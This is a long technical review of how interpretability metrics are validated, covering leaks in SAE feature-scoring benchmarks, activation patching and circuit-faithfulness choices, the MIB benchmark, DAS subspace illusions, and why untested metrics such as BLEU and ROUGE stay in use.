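| Fuzzing runs | Count rule that knows n | Rule that doesn't know n | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, first 500 features | 0.969 | 0.905 | 0.838 |
| GPT-2, 500 further features | 0.959 | 0.902 | 0.844 |
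| Gemma-2-2B, 12 features | 0.981 | 0.837 | 0.794 |

The count rule has an unfair advantage because the code calculates n from the activations that the scorer is supposed to predict. The second rule answers "yes" if a text has fewer marks than the most heavily marked text in the run. Chen found it after looking at the first 500 features, then froze the rule and registered a test on 500 others, where it did almost as well. On Gemma, its lead over the language models could easily be due to chance, as the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.134 to 0.171.

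Even the second rule needs the marks from a whole run, while the language models are given five texts at a time. Another rule needs only one text and returns "yes" if the marks in it form one unbroken stretch. It scored 0.924 on the first GPT-2 features but only 0.730 on Gemma, below the language models' scores.

Neuronpedia stored the language models' answers but not the marks, so Chen reconstructed the marks with the site's published code. The code reproduced the stored order of the texts in all 2,030 runs checked, which makes a serious mistake in the reconstruction unlikely.

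### Giveaways in other scores

Current delphi has a different flaw. In 32-token texts that Chen built by following its code, all the inactive texts had a mark at position 24, but only 4.3% of the active ones did. A rule that checks only this position separated the two groups with a balanced accuracy of 0.978. SAEBench avoids the problem because it uses detection, which has no marks.

The texts used in simulation can also reveal where the activity is. Neuronpedia cuts its GPT-2 texts around the highest activation, so it falls on the middle token in 91.3% of active texts. Predicting activity only on the middle token, without using any description, gives an average correlation of 0.732 with the real activations.

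In OpenAI's 2023 data, the texts with the highest activations come first in each file. Across 400 neurons, predicting 1 throughout the first five texts and 0 elsewhere gave an average correlation of 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations got 0.160. GPT-4 didn't have the file order, so it couldn't have used this method. But the result shows that predictions can get a fair correlation by identifying which texts activate a neuron, even if they don't identify which words do.

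### Did the language models use the giveaways?

To find out, Chen looked at active texts that happened to have n marks, which the count rule gets wrong. A language model that relied on the number of marks should have rejected these texts more often, but neither of the two main scorers, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.1 70B, did so to any meaningful extent.

The evidence on position is less clear. The middle token is nearly always marked in active texts and almost never in inactive ones. When it was unmarked in an active text, Gemini accepted the text 24 percentage points less often than other active texts in the same run. Those texts might be harder, but Llama accepted them only about 4 points less often, a difference that could be chance.

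Chen then gave each inactive text the marks of an active one, so the marks no longer showed which texts were active. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, which is chance. When Chen reran Llama on the same texts, its score changed by only 0.001, which is fairly strong evidence that Llama hadn't needed the marks. Chen couldn't repeat the test with Gemini 2.0 Flash because Google had retired it.

A fuzzing score of 0.84 on the original items doesn't by itself show that a description is any good, because a rule that ignores the description can score higher. Chen argues that to count as evidence, a score should beat every such rule on the same items and should drop to their level or below when the scorer gets a description of a different feature.

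Scorers can meet this standard. Chen cut new 64-token texts at random points, so the position of the highest activation was no longer predictable. Jev, a commercial model that picks from fixed answer options, got an average simulation score of 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama 3.1 8B got 0.194 and 0.019, so it also used the descriptions, but it didn't clearly beat a rule given the best position for each feature.

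A scorer trained on Neuronpedia's texts would be a bigger worry. Chen trained a small model to predict which tokens activate a feature. On new features, it scored 0.526 with descriptions and 0.438 without them, so most of its performance didn't require a description.

### Are the published rankings wrong?

Inflated scores don't necessarily change which feature or SAE ranks higher. For 49 features, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's texts had a rank correlation of 0.732 with its scores on the new texts, and Chen's registered test found no sign that the giveaway had distorted the ranking. The test result is only weak reassurance, because nobody knows whether the test would catch a real distortion. When Chen planted a giveaway on purpose, the test detected no harm in any of 200 tries, but the planted giveaway had barely changed the ranking.

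Chen checked one published comparison more directly. Paulo and colleagues had reported a median fuzzing score of 0.76 for an SAE with 131,000 features and 0.73 for one with 16,000, both trained on Gemma-2-9B. The count rule does slightly worse on the larger SAE, so a scorer that relied on it would have narrowed the gap. With Llama as the scorer, removing the giveaway from the marks changed the gap by only 0.004. However, even with the original marks, Llama's scores were slightly higher for the smaller SAE, by a margin that could be chance, so the rerun neither reproduced the published ranking nor showed it to be wrong.

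## Do intervention-based measures avoid these problems?

Intervention-based measures change an activation, run the model again and record the effect on the output. This directly tests whether the activation affects what the model writes. Descriptions that predict when a feature is active don't show this, and neither do attention weights or activation thresholds, because all these metrics read a network without changing it. The result of an intervention still depends on what researchers put in place of the activation and how they measure the output.

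### From reading activations to changing them

Barez and colleagues recount that between 2016 and 2019, researchers catalogued much of the information in language models' activations. The researchers' main tool was the probe, a simple classifier trained to detect a property, such as a word's grammatical category, from the activations.

A probe can predict a property from a model's activations even if the model doesn't use that property or hasn't learned anything. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, a probe predicted the sentiment of film reviews with some success from a BERT with random weights. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite a trained model whose activations clearly encoded moral framing, but the encoding had no measurable effect on the model's verdicts.

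### Activation patching

The standard intervention is activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe it in three steps:

1. Run the model on a clean prompt, "The Eiffel Tower is in", and save its activations.
2. Run it on a corrupted prompt, "The Colosseum is in".
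3. Run the corrupted prompt again, but replace one component's activation with the saved one.

If the answer changes from "Rome" to "Paris", the component probably matters for recalling the location. Researchers often measure the change with the logit difference (LD). A logit is the model's score for a token before softmax, and here LD is the logit of "Paris" minus that of "Rome". The normalized effect is

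effect = (LD_patched − LD_corrupted) / (LD_clean − LD_corrupted)

If LD is 5 on the clean prompt, −3 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the effect is 4/8 = 0.5.

Researchers can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, warn that the two directions are not symmetric. Restoring a clean activation tests whether it is sufficient for the behavior, while inserting a corrupted one tests whether the original was necessary. Suppose a model gives the right answer if either of two heads is active, and both are active on the clean prompt. Restoring either head fully restores the right answer, an effect of 1, but corrupting either one changes nothing, an effect of 0.

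TransformerLens, a software library that Neel Nanda and Joseph Bloom released in 2022, made these experiments easy. With a few lines of code, a user can save a model's activations and replace any of them during a run. AutoCircuit, a later library that supports TransformerLens models, patches many connections quickly and offers several kinds of replacement value.

### Circuits and their faithfulness

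A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections that is supposed to carry out a particular task. To test one, researchers usually ablate everything outside it, which means replacing those activations with values meant to remove their information. They then check whether the model still behaves the same way. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, define the circuit's faithfulness as

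f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, N is the full model, C is the model with only the circuit intact, and ∅ is the model with everything ablated. A score of 1 means the circuit matches the full model.

The best-studied task is indirect object identification (IOI). The model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to" with "Mary". Imagine a model in which three heads contribute to the logit difference between "Mary" and "John":

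- Head 1 favors the right name. It adds 4 here, and −4 when the names are swapped and "John" is right.
- Head 2 always adds 1 in favor of "Mary".
- Head 3 works against the right name. It adds −1 here, and 1 when the names are swapped.

The full model's logit difference is 4 + 1 − 1 = 4. The table tests a circuit that contains only head 1.

| Ablated heads get | m(∅) | m(C) | Faithfulness f | m(C) / m(N) |
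|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 4 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Their average over both prompts | 1 | 5 | 1.33 | 1.25 |
| Their value on the swapped prompt | −2 | 6 | 1.33 | 1.50 |

With zeros, the circuit looks perfect because the two missing heads' effects happen to cancel. The other replacements keep head 2's constant preference but remove head 3's opposition, so the circuit overshoots. The last column uses a ratio without the baseline m(∅), which some researchers prefer, and its value differs for each replacement.

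### How the setup changed the results

Zhang and Nanda were, to their knowledge, the first to study systematically how such choices affect activation patching. They compared two ways of corrupting a prompt. One adds random noise to the vectors of the key words, and the other swaps those words for similar ones, as with the Colosseum. A well-known study had used noise to argue that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle layers. With noise, Zhang and Nanda also found a clear peak around layer 16, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped words. On some arithmetic tasks in another model, swapping words gave the sharper result.

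Adding noise may put the model into a state that it never reaches on real text. On the indirect object identification (IOI) task, certain heads in GPT-2 small normally give the correct name an average attention weight of 0.58. After noise was added, they split their attention between the two names, at 0.26 and 0.21. Restoring the heads that normally guide them recovered only about half of the logit difference, whereas after a word swap, restoring the same heads recovered all of it.

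The results also depended on the output measure. Two attention heads in GPT-2 small make the right answer less likely, but researchers can miss them if they measure probability. When a corrupted prompt has already lowered the right answer's probability to 0.03, restoring a harmful head can't lower it by more than 0.03. Logits have no such floor, so Zhang and Nanda recommended measuring logit difference. They also recommended corrupting prompts by swapping words where possible.

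Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found similar problems with whole circuits. They reviewed seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same ablation procedure. They then retested Wang and colleagues' IOI circuit in GPT-2 small, which had originally been reported to recover 87% of the full model's logit difference. When they ablated connections instead of whole heads, at the token positions that the circuit specifies, the median recovery was well over 100%. This is arguably the fairer test, because Wang and colleagues had defined their circuit by its connections. Some other procedures gave scores below zero.

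The score even changed depending on whether the logit differences were averaged before or after computing the percentage. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.1, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Averaging first gives 2/2.05, or 98%. Computing the percentage for each prompt first gives 75% and 1,000%, which average 538%. On real prompts, Miller and colleagues found outliers in the tens of thousands of percent, so a circuit can look faithful on average while matching the model poorly on many individual prompts.

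Some of this sensitivity is reasonable, because different ablations test different claims. Setting activations to zero removes all the information they carry, including any information that a name should come next. Replacing them with their average over similar sentences keeps that information and removes only what varies between the sentences.

Miller and colleagues used tiny transformers compiled from a known program to show that the correct circuit can depend on the ablation method. In one transformer, a connection carried only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. The connection is essential if ablation sets its value to zero, but unnecessary if ablation replaces its value with one from another input. An earlier study had used the zero-ablation circuit to judge three circuit-finding algorithms that relied on replacement from another input, and all three seemed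 to make mistakes. When connection-level versions of the algorithms were judged against the circuit defined by the same kind of ablation they used, all three recovered it perfectly.

### The MIB benchmark

By 2025, researchers still hadn't agreed on a standard. Mueller and colleagues write that faithfulness "is often defined ad hoc". Their Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) specifies the prompts, the replacement inputs and the formula, and keeps a private test set. It covers four tasks, and its main models have up to 8 billion parameters.

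Mueller and colleagues also noticed that researchers had been using "faithfulness" for two different goals, so they split it in two. Let f(k) be the faithfulness of a circuit that contains a share k of the model's connections:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(k) dk,  CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(k)| dk

CPR is higher for circuits that perform the task better, even if they outperform the full model. CMD measures the distance from the full model's behavior, so zero is best. In the example with three heads, leaving out head 3 improves CPR but worsens CMD. On IOI in Gemma-2-2B, one leading method had a CPR of 3.20 and a CMD of 0.04. These scores must come from different sets of circuits, because a set with a CMD of 0.04 must have a CPR between 0.96 and 1.04.

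CMD easily distinguishes the best methods' circuits from the benchmark's randomized baseline. On IOI, random circuits scored between 0.69 and 0.75, while the best method for each model scored between 0.01 and 0.03. But circuits found with the same kind of ablation the benchmark uses generally scored best, as Mueller and colleagues expected. This resembles the deletion tests, where an attribution method does better if its baseline matches the tester's fill value.

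MIB also includes a model trained to contain a known circuit. On this model, patching each connection exactly identified the true connections less accurately than random scores did (0.28 against 0.44, where 1 is perfect). Fast gradient-based approximations scored between 0.71 and 0.81. Mueller and colleagues ran the exact method on fewer examples because it was so slow, which may explain part of its low score. The exact method also tests connections one at a time, so it can miss effects that appear only when several change together.

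*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition that used MIB. Three teams entered eight methods for finding circuits, and one team entered two methods for locating variables inside a model. One successful circuit-finding method resampled the training data and dropped connections whose estimated effect kept changing sign, which is effectively a reliability check. The leaderboard stayed open, but four entrants are too few to call MIB the field's standard. MIB makes comparisons between methods much fairer, though its scores still describe behavior under one kind of ablation.

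### Patching a learned direction

Researchers also patch single directions in a layer's activation space, because a model may store a concept across many neurons. Distributed alignment search (DAS) trains the direction until the patch changes the output as desired. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) showed that such a patch can work through a pathway that the model doesn't normally use.

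Their smallest example has three hidden units and simply copies its input:

h = (x, 0, x),  y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃ = x

The first unit varies with the input but is disconnected from the output. The second could affect the output but is dormant, meaning it is zero for every input. The third carries the input to the output. Patching from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along the direction halfway between the first two units, changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2·2 + 1 = 5. The patch has exactly the expected effect without changing the third unit, because the difference in the disconnected unit activates the dormant one.

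They then looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the IOI task. The table shows how much patching one layer's neurons reduced the logit difference favoring the correct name, and how often it flipped the model's answer.

| What they patched | Reduction in logit difference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| All of the layer's neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| One learned direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |

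One direction within the layer seemed to matter a lot for flipping the answer, even though the layer as a whole contributed nothing. Makelov and colleagues still accepted one direction found by the method as faithful, after further tests. That direction was learned in the residual stream, the running total that passes information between layers. It reduced the logit difference by 140.7%, and by 127.5% without its disconnected part.

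Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), a group that includes the developers of DAS, rejected the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They argued that the activations produced by real inputs will usually vary in disconnected directions too, so a good direction can have a disconnected part. In the three-unit network, they calculated that removing this part from the third unit, which the network uses to compute its output, lowers the patched output from 5 to 1.8. The test would therefore flag the direction that Makelov and colleagues consider correct.

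That number depends on whether the vector is rescaled after the disconnected part is removed. The remaining vector is shorter than 1, and patching along a direction requires a vector of length 1. Rescaling it gives an output of 5 again, so the test doesn't flag the third unit. But the test doesn't flag the supposedly illusory direction either, because both directions reduce to the same vector in this network. The example still supports a weaker form of the objection, that the test can't always distinguish the two. Makelov and colleagues note that the distinction is artificial in the toy network, since rotating the hidden layer swaps the two directions.

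Wu and colleagues also considered the GPT-2 evidence weak, because the patch flipped only 4.2% of answers. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components share this signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by nearly half is significant even if it rarely flips the answer on its own.

Makelov and colleagues establish that a successful patch is not enough to show that a model normally uses the patched direction. The reply shows that a direction can have a disconnected part without being wrong, and that people can reasonably disagree about the label. It doesn't explain away the contrast between the whole layer and the single direction, which I find the most convincing part of the original paper.

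Tanyel and Ayvaz turned that contrast into a general check in November 2026. They proved that, to a first approximation, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. If a whole state moves the output by 4, one part might move it by 6 and the rest by −2. A training objective that rewards bigger effects will tend to find the part that moves it by 6. On CausalGym, a benchmark with 29 grammar tasks, DAS typically scored two to three times as high as patching the whole state. In their own experiments, Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, so that it aimed for the whole state's effect, and most of the excess disappeared.

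A larger effect is therefore not better evidence that a method has found the right direction. But a direction isn't necessarily wrong because patching it has a larger effect than patching the whole component. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues accepted also exceeded the 123.6% effect of patching the whole residual stream.

### Several circuits for one behavior

Two circuits can both be perfectly faithful and still give incompatible explanations, so a perfect score can't establish that a circuit is the only one. In the earlier example of two heads that are each sufficient, a circuit containing only one of the heads would have a faithfulness of 1, whichever head it was. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination, and cites 2025 work by Méloux and colleagues, who searched toy networks exhaustively and found many incompatible explanations of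 the same behavior, even in random networks. Such a search is possible only because the networks are tiny, so we can't infer from the result how many rival circuits a large model has.

Researchers use causal abstraction to test a more ambitious claim, that a network implements a particular algorithm. Suppose a model adds 17 and 25, and researchers think they have found where it stores the carried 1. They replace the value stored there with the value from when the model adds 30 and 47, which needs no carry. If they are right, the model should now answer 32 instead of 42. The share of such predictions that are correct is called interchange intervention accuracy.

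Researchers find the carry with an alignment map, which translates activations into the algorithm's variables and back. Sutter and colleagues showed in 2025 that causal abstraction becomes vacuous if this map can be any function, and it can then succeed even on random networks. A flexible enough map can itself compute the carry from the activations, then produce new activations that make the rest of the network give the expected answer. High accuracy is then weak evidence about how the network works, because the map does the arithmetic.

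This result doesn't fully apply to methods like DAS, which allow only linear maps. But Tanyel and Ayvaz report that Sutter and colleagues sometimes got higher accuracy with a linear map than the network itself had on the task. Restricting the map helps, but it doesn't guarantee that the accuracy comes entirely from the network.

### An audit of causal claims

An identification assumption is a condition that must hold for a causal conclusion to follow from a measurement. For activation patching, one such assumption is that the patch doesn't activate a dormant pathway. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether papers state these assumptions. In their largest audit, two coders found that none of the 30 papers had a section on them. Between 19 and 26 papers, depending on how disagreements were resolved, used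 a metric such as faithfulness as causal support without separately stating the assumptions behind it.

The audit's result of 0 of 30 is weaker evidence than it sounds. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling at random, so the shares can't be generalized to the field. The two coders also read only titles, abstracts and basic details such as the venue, and an abstract would rarely show whether the main text has such a section. A smaller audit, coded by only one person, searched the main texts of ten papers. It also found no dedicated section, but six of the papers discussed their assumptions in part.

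Agreement between the two coders was low on some questions. Cohen's κ, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.26 for how far a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 for whether it used a metric in their place. The coders disagreed partly about whether an informal mention of limitations counts as disclosure. Lin and Liu see this as another reason for the disclosure rules they propose, but it also makes their count of 19 to 26 a rough estimate.

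## Why do untested metrics stay in use?

Most of the metrics that did badly in tests are still in use. The table shows when researchers proposed five kinds of metric, when an early library made them easy to compute, and when someone first tested them systematically.

| Metric | Proposed | Early library | First systematic test | Result | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weights as importance | 2014–2015 | Jones's visualizer, 2017; BertViz, December 2018 | Jain and Wallace, February 2019 | Weak agreement with other measures | Common; BertViz carries a warning |
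| Gradient maps | 2013 | iNNvestigate, August 2018; Captum, October 2019 | Adebayo and colleagues, 2018 | Plain gradient passed, guided backpropagation failed | Captum offers both |
| Network Dissection thresholds | 2017 | The method's own code, 2017 | Oikarinen and colleagues, 2025 | Overlap score passed; nobody tested the fixed cutoffs | Overlap score in use, cutoffs vary |
| SAE scores | 2023 | SAELens, about April 2024 | Heap and colleagues, January 2025 | Random models scored close to trained ones | In use, with some newer versions |
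| Circuit faithfulness | 2022 | TransformerLens, 2022 | Miller and colleagues, 2024 | Score depends on the ablation method | MIB has offered fixed settings since 2025 |

### Did adoption come before testing?

Papers had presented attention weights as explanations for about four years before Jain and Wallace tested them. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, dates the first BertViz code to December 2018, two months before the test. Vig notes that Jones's visualizer was already available by then in Google's Tensor2Tensor library.

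SAE scores and circuit faithfulness also spread before they were tested, but the gap was shorter. SAELens, a library for training and analyzing SAEs, was first released around April 2024, according to Ecosyste.ms' *sae-lens* page. Heap and colleagues' results on randomly initialized models came about nine months later. "Untested" is too strong for some of these scores, since EleutherAI had compared detection and fuzzing with simulation before releasing them.

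Gradient maps only partly fit the pattern. Researchers published them for five years before the randomization test, but iNNvestigate came out in the same year as the test. Captum came out a year later, so its developers included guided backpropagation when the method's failure was already public. Network Dissection is also a mixed case. Bau and colleagues tested their labels in the original paper, but eight years passed before anyone compared the overlap score with alternatives under the same conditions. The score did well in that comparison.

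These five cases can't show how long metrics usually go untested, because the table includes only metrics that somebody eventually tested.

### Did use fall after the criticism?

The available download figures show no fall, though downloads are a poor measure of use. SAELens had 2,577 downloads in a month around June 2024 and 16,800 in a month by April 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms. By May 2026 it had 18,241 a week, according to DepScope's *sae-lens* page, or roughly 79,000 a month. Most of that growth came after the tests on random models.

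Downloads can outnumber users because automated systems install the same package repeatedly, and installing one package can also install another. TransformerLens had 19,350 downloads a week at about the same time, according to DepScope's *transformer-lens* page, but many of those could have come from SAELens installations, because SAELens requires TransformerLens.

Where people get the software also matters. In April 2025, SAELens had 313 stars on GitHub and the rival library dictionary_learning had 253, but SAELens had 87 times as many downloads from the Python Package Index. The dictionary_learning package had been on the index for only two months, and many of its users had probably copied the code from GitHub.

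code.gouv.fr's *Package Usage* page lists 228,803 downloads of Captum in one month, no later than June 2025. That number covers every method in the library, so we can't tell from it how many people ran guided backpropagation. BertViz went from 7,356 stars in April 2025 to 8,073 in May 2026, but people rarely remove stars, so the count might not fall even if use did.

BertViz's documentation changed after the criticism. It now warns that attention is not necessarily an explanation, citing three papers, the latest from September 2019, and links to an October 2020 paper on the alternative it recommends. The current wording was therefore written at least 22 months after the software was released. It's unclear whether the warning changed what anyone did, and some users have good reasons to look at attention weights anyway.

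### What researchers say about their choices

*Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods* (Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 34 people about a recent project in which they had explained an already trained model. Asked why they chose their method, 52.9% said it was easy to implement or well documented, 47.1% said it was popular, and 29.4% said rigorous research backed it.

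Respondents could give several reasons, so a person who valued ease may have valued rigor too. The survey was also small, so its 95% intervals are wide, at about 37% to 69% for ease and 17% to 46% for rigor. These intervals assume a random sample, which the survey did not have. About 70% of respondents worked in academia, so the survey is weak evidence about industry.

Feature attribution, the most common class of methods, received 24 mentions spread over 16 techniques. This is evidence against the idea that a few popular methods have crowded out the rest.

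The same paper, presented at the ICML conference, covers 617 explainability papers from six machine learning conferences. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Flash, a Google language model, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each paper. The model classified 77% as mainly proposing a new method, 17% as proposing a new evaluation metric and 11% as containing a formal definition of interpretability or explainability.

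To check the model, the researchers answered 25 randomly chosen questions themselves and agreed with it 88% of the time. An error rate of around 12% makes little difference to the 77% figure, but it could account for all of the 11% figure. If no paper contained a formal definition and the model wrongly answered "yes" 12% of the time, it would report about the same result. Errors may be rarer on that particular question, but a sample of 25 spread over 20 questions is too small to show this.

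The sample is also broader than the paper's argument, which is about explanations of models that weren't designed to be interpretable. By the model's count, only about 25% of the 617 papers were mainly about such explanations, while 50% were about models that are interpretable by design. Nobody asked the same questions about papers from other parts of machine learning, where new methods may be just as dominant.

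### Ready-made code

Convenience has more direct evidence behind it than any other possible reason that untested metrics stay in use. Developers openly aim for it. *TDHook* (2025), which presents an interpretability library, explains that ready-to-use methods let non-experts apply interpretability through simple function calls. In BertViz, a user who has loaded a model and run it on a sentence can see every attention head with one more line of code.

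Citation data are consistent with this. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) reports that papers with public code at five large conferences averaged more than twice as many citations as papers without it. This is only a correlation, as the paper acknowledges, and well-funded groups may both share more code and attract more citations.

*Benchmark of Benchmarks* (2026) has more detailed evidence from safety benchmarks for language models. Papers whose code ran without changes had significantly more citations, adjusted for age, than papers without accessible code (p = 0.005). Papers whose code needed changes showed no significant advantage, though that comparison may have included too few papers to detect one. None of the measures of code quality correlated significantly with adoption. If interpretability works the same way, people adopt code that runs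 without changes, and careful engineering beyond that does little to increase adoption.

No published study seems to isolate the causal effect of software libraries on which interpretability metrics people use. Choodari-Oskooei and Morris (2016), in the *Stata Journal*, call user-friendly software a major factor in the uptake of statistical methods, but they do not measure its effect. The influence could also run the other way, since developers tend to add methods that are already popular.

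Existing software offers a few natural experiments. For example, iNNvestigate left out Grad-CAM in 2018, so one could compare how often Keras users chose Grad-CAM with how often PyTorch users chose it after Captum added it. The comparison would be imperfect because Grad-CAM is simple enough for many people to code themselves.

### Settings that nobody revisits

The best evidence about defaults comes from psychology. Factor analysis summarizes the answers to many questions with a few underlying factors, and the researcher must decide how many to keep. A popular rule keeps every factor with an eigenvalue above 1, meaning that the factor accounts for more variation than a single question does. The eigenvalues always average 1, so the rule will keep at least one factor even when the data are 20 columns of random numbers.

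In 1986, Zwick and Velicer compared four such rules on simulated data. The eigenvalue rule was the least accurate and consistently kept too many factors, according to the British Psychological Society's *Finding the magic number*. Parallel analysis, one of the two best rules, compares the eigenvalues with those from random data, so it includes a randomized baseline.

Nearly two decades later, Kellow's (2005) *Exploratory Factor Analysis in Two Measurement Journals* found that many authors in these specialist journals still used the eigenvalue rule. The British Psychological Society's article suggests that software may be to blame, because the statistics program SPSS offered only this rule and one other inferior option. This is a plausible explanation for a well-documented habit, but the article doesn't test it.

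Interpretability researchers have similar habits. They reused Network Dissection's two cutoffs for years with hardly any new justification, and both major gradient libraries default to a zero baseline for integrated gradients. Nobody seems to have counted how many users keep such defaults, so their influence on published results is mostly inferred.

Users may leave a setting alone because they have no basis for changing it. In the ICML survey, 26.5% of respondents found it unclear how to choose a method's parameters. Moshkovitz and colleagues point out that developers often don't specify what a parameter means for the explanation. LIME, for instance, fits a simple model to the inputs near the one it explains. The user has to choose how near, without a definition of what aspect of the explanation this choice should control.

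### Plausible output and no answer key

An invalid metric can stay in use for years if its output looks sensible. Van der Ben and colleagues give an example in which a language model described the same Apertus-8B SAE feature five times, each time from a different random draw of example texts.

| Draw | Description | Simulation score | Detection score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | "Proper nouns, often capitalized, appearing at the beginning" | −0.125 | 0.600 |
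| 1 | "Biographical information, often including names" | 0.166 | 0.600 |
| 2 | "Specific names or titles followed by a brief description" | 0.529 | 0.500 |
| 3 | "Proper nouns, often names of people, places" | 0.148 | 0.650 |
| 4 | "Specific names, places, or technical terms" | −0.472 | 0.650 |

All five descriptions sound reasonable, so someone who ran the procedure once would probably accept the one they got. They would have no reason to suspect that another draw could get a negative simulation score instead of a fairly good one. The draw with the best simulation score also had the worst detection score.

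*Interpretability Creationism* (Saphra, 2023) compares interpretations based on patterns found in a model to just-so stories about how animals got their traits. Its examples include attention patterns that follow grammar and neurons that respond to one kind of input. A model may contain such patterns without using them, because they can be leftovers or side effects of training. This is an opinion piece, and Saphra admits to having published similar analyses.

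The ICML survey shows how often people rely on appearances. Of its respondents, 44.1% compared explanations with expert knowledge, which tests plausibility more than faithfulness. Another 14.7% did not evaluate correctness and assumed the explanations were right because they matched expectations.

In genomics, Zhou and colleagues found that most papers reported only one to three cases in which an explanation agreed with known biology, usually without disclosing whether others had failed. Only 2.81% checked an explanation in a wet lab. If a method matches known biology on 5% of sequences by chance, a researcher who looks at 100 sequences can expect about five matches, enough for a figure.

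Running a method is much easier than checking its result. Only 11.8% of the survey's respondents had trouble finding an easy off-the-shelf implementation, but 44.1% did not know how to check an explanation's quality. Users notice a crash immediately, but they won't notice that an attribution map highlights the wrong words unless they already know the right ones. It seems hard to doubt that this helps keep untested metrics in use, though any estimate of how much is an inference.

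Some users also lack an alternative. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) describes companies that explain off-the-shelf models for insurance and loan decisions because they don't have the expertise to build competitive models that are interpretable by design. Criticism of attribution maps won't change much for such a company unless it comes with a usable alternative.

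### Comparisons and rewards

A researcher who proposes a new method usually has to show that it beats the old ones, and the easiest way is to report the same metrics as earlier papers. According to the model's coding of the 617 papers, 74% compare their work with existing methods. A researcher who changed Network Dissection's 0.04 cutoff would have to recompute the scores of every earlier network or give up the comparison. The need for comparison is a good reason to keep a flawed metric, at least for a while, but nobody has measured how often researchers keep one for that reason.

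The rewards for testing are harder to determine. New methods predominate, which suggests that researchers expect conferences to value them, and Moshkovitz and colleagues ask reviewers to treat evaluation design as a contribution in its own right. But new methods could also predominate because researchers enjoy inventing methods more than testing them.

Testing seems to stop once people other than a method's developers start using it. *What's meant by explainable model* (2023) reviewed 187 papers that applied explanation methods to practical problems and called the resulting models explainable. Most did not evaluate the explanations. The review notes that evaluation is common in papers that propose a new method or compare several. Much of the testing therefore falls to people who want their own method to do well.

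Researchers can also gain recognition by criticizing metrics. Moshkovitz and colleagues describe critiques such as the 2018 sanity checks as influential and recommend them as models. But a routine check that finds nothing wrong with a metric may be rewarded very differently from a famous critique, and the field probably lacks these routine checks.

### BLEU and ROUGE

Research on language generation has a longer record of what happens when a field depends on the same convenient metrics. BLEU, introduced in 2002, measures how many short word sequences a machine translation shares with a human translation. The software has to split both texts into tokens before counting, and different programs split them differently.

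Suppose the machine writes "a well-known song" and the human wrote "the well-known singer". If the scoring program counts "well-known" as one token, one of the machine's three tokens matches, or 33%. If it splits the word into "well", "-" and "known", three of five match, and the same translation scores 60%.

In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores* (2018), Matt Post found that BLEU scores differed by up to 1.8 points on a 100-point scale between common configurations, more than many of the improvements that papers reported. The main cause was how researchers had processed the human translations used for comparison. Post released SacreBLEU, a program that handles this processing and prints a short code recording the settings, so that researchers can check whether scores from two papers are comparable.

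The default settings in the SacreBLEU library made BLEU scores more consistent across research groups, but agreement on how to count shared words doesn't show that the count measures translation quality.

ROUGE, a similar metric for summaries, introduced in 2004, had worse problems. Grusky (2023) reviewed more than two thousand publications that used it and found that they routinely omitted important settings and often used evaluation protocols that differed in ways that affected the scores. Thousands of papers had used nonstandard packages whose defects produced provably incorrect scores. According to the summary in *ROUGE Metric*, a guide by the company Galileo, 76% of the papers that cited a ROUGE package cited one with scoring errors, and only 5% of papers listed their configuration.

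Most papers don't cite their software, so Grusky could not estimate the total damage. But Grusky's findings are the clearest evidence that packages can spread errors, because anyone who installed a faulty version got wrong numbers, whatever their reason for choosing ROUGE. The findings don't show that the packages made ROUGE popular.

Even correct ROUGE scores may not predict how useful a summary is in practice. In *Why is ROUGE so popular*, Reiter (2022) knew of no solid evidence that they do. The evidence Reiter did know of, a student project and a few earlier studies, suggested that they don't. This is a weak reason to reject ROUGE, but it also leaves a field's main metric with little support after 18 years.

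### The case for ad hoc metrics

Someone has to propose a metric before anyone can test it, so requiring proof first could keep useful metrics from appearing. Network Dissection's overlap score and the gradient's length both did well when researchers finally tested them, and researchers would have had neither if they had waited for a theory of importance.

A shared metric can also allow progress even if it is quite inaccurate. Suppose a metric has a correlation of r with the quality that researchers care about, and both follow a normal distribution. If we compare two randomly chosen methods, the chance that the one with the higher score is truly better is

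P = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

| Correlation r | Chance of picking the better method |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.9 | 86% |

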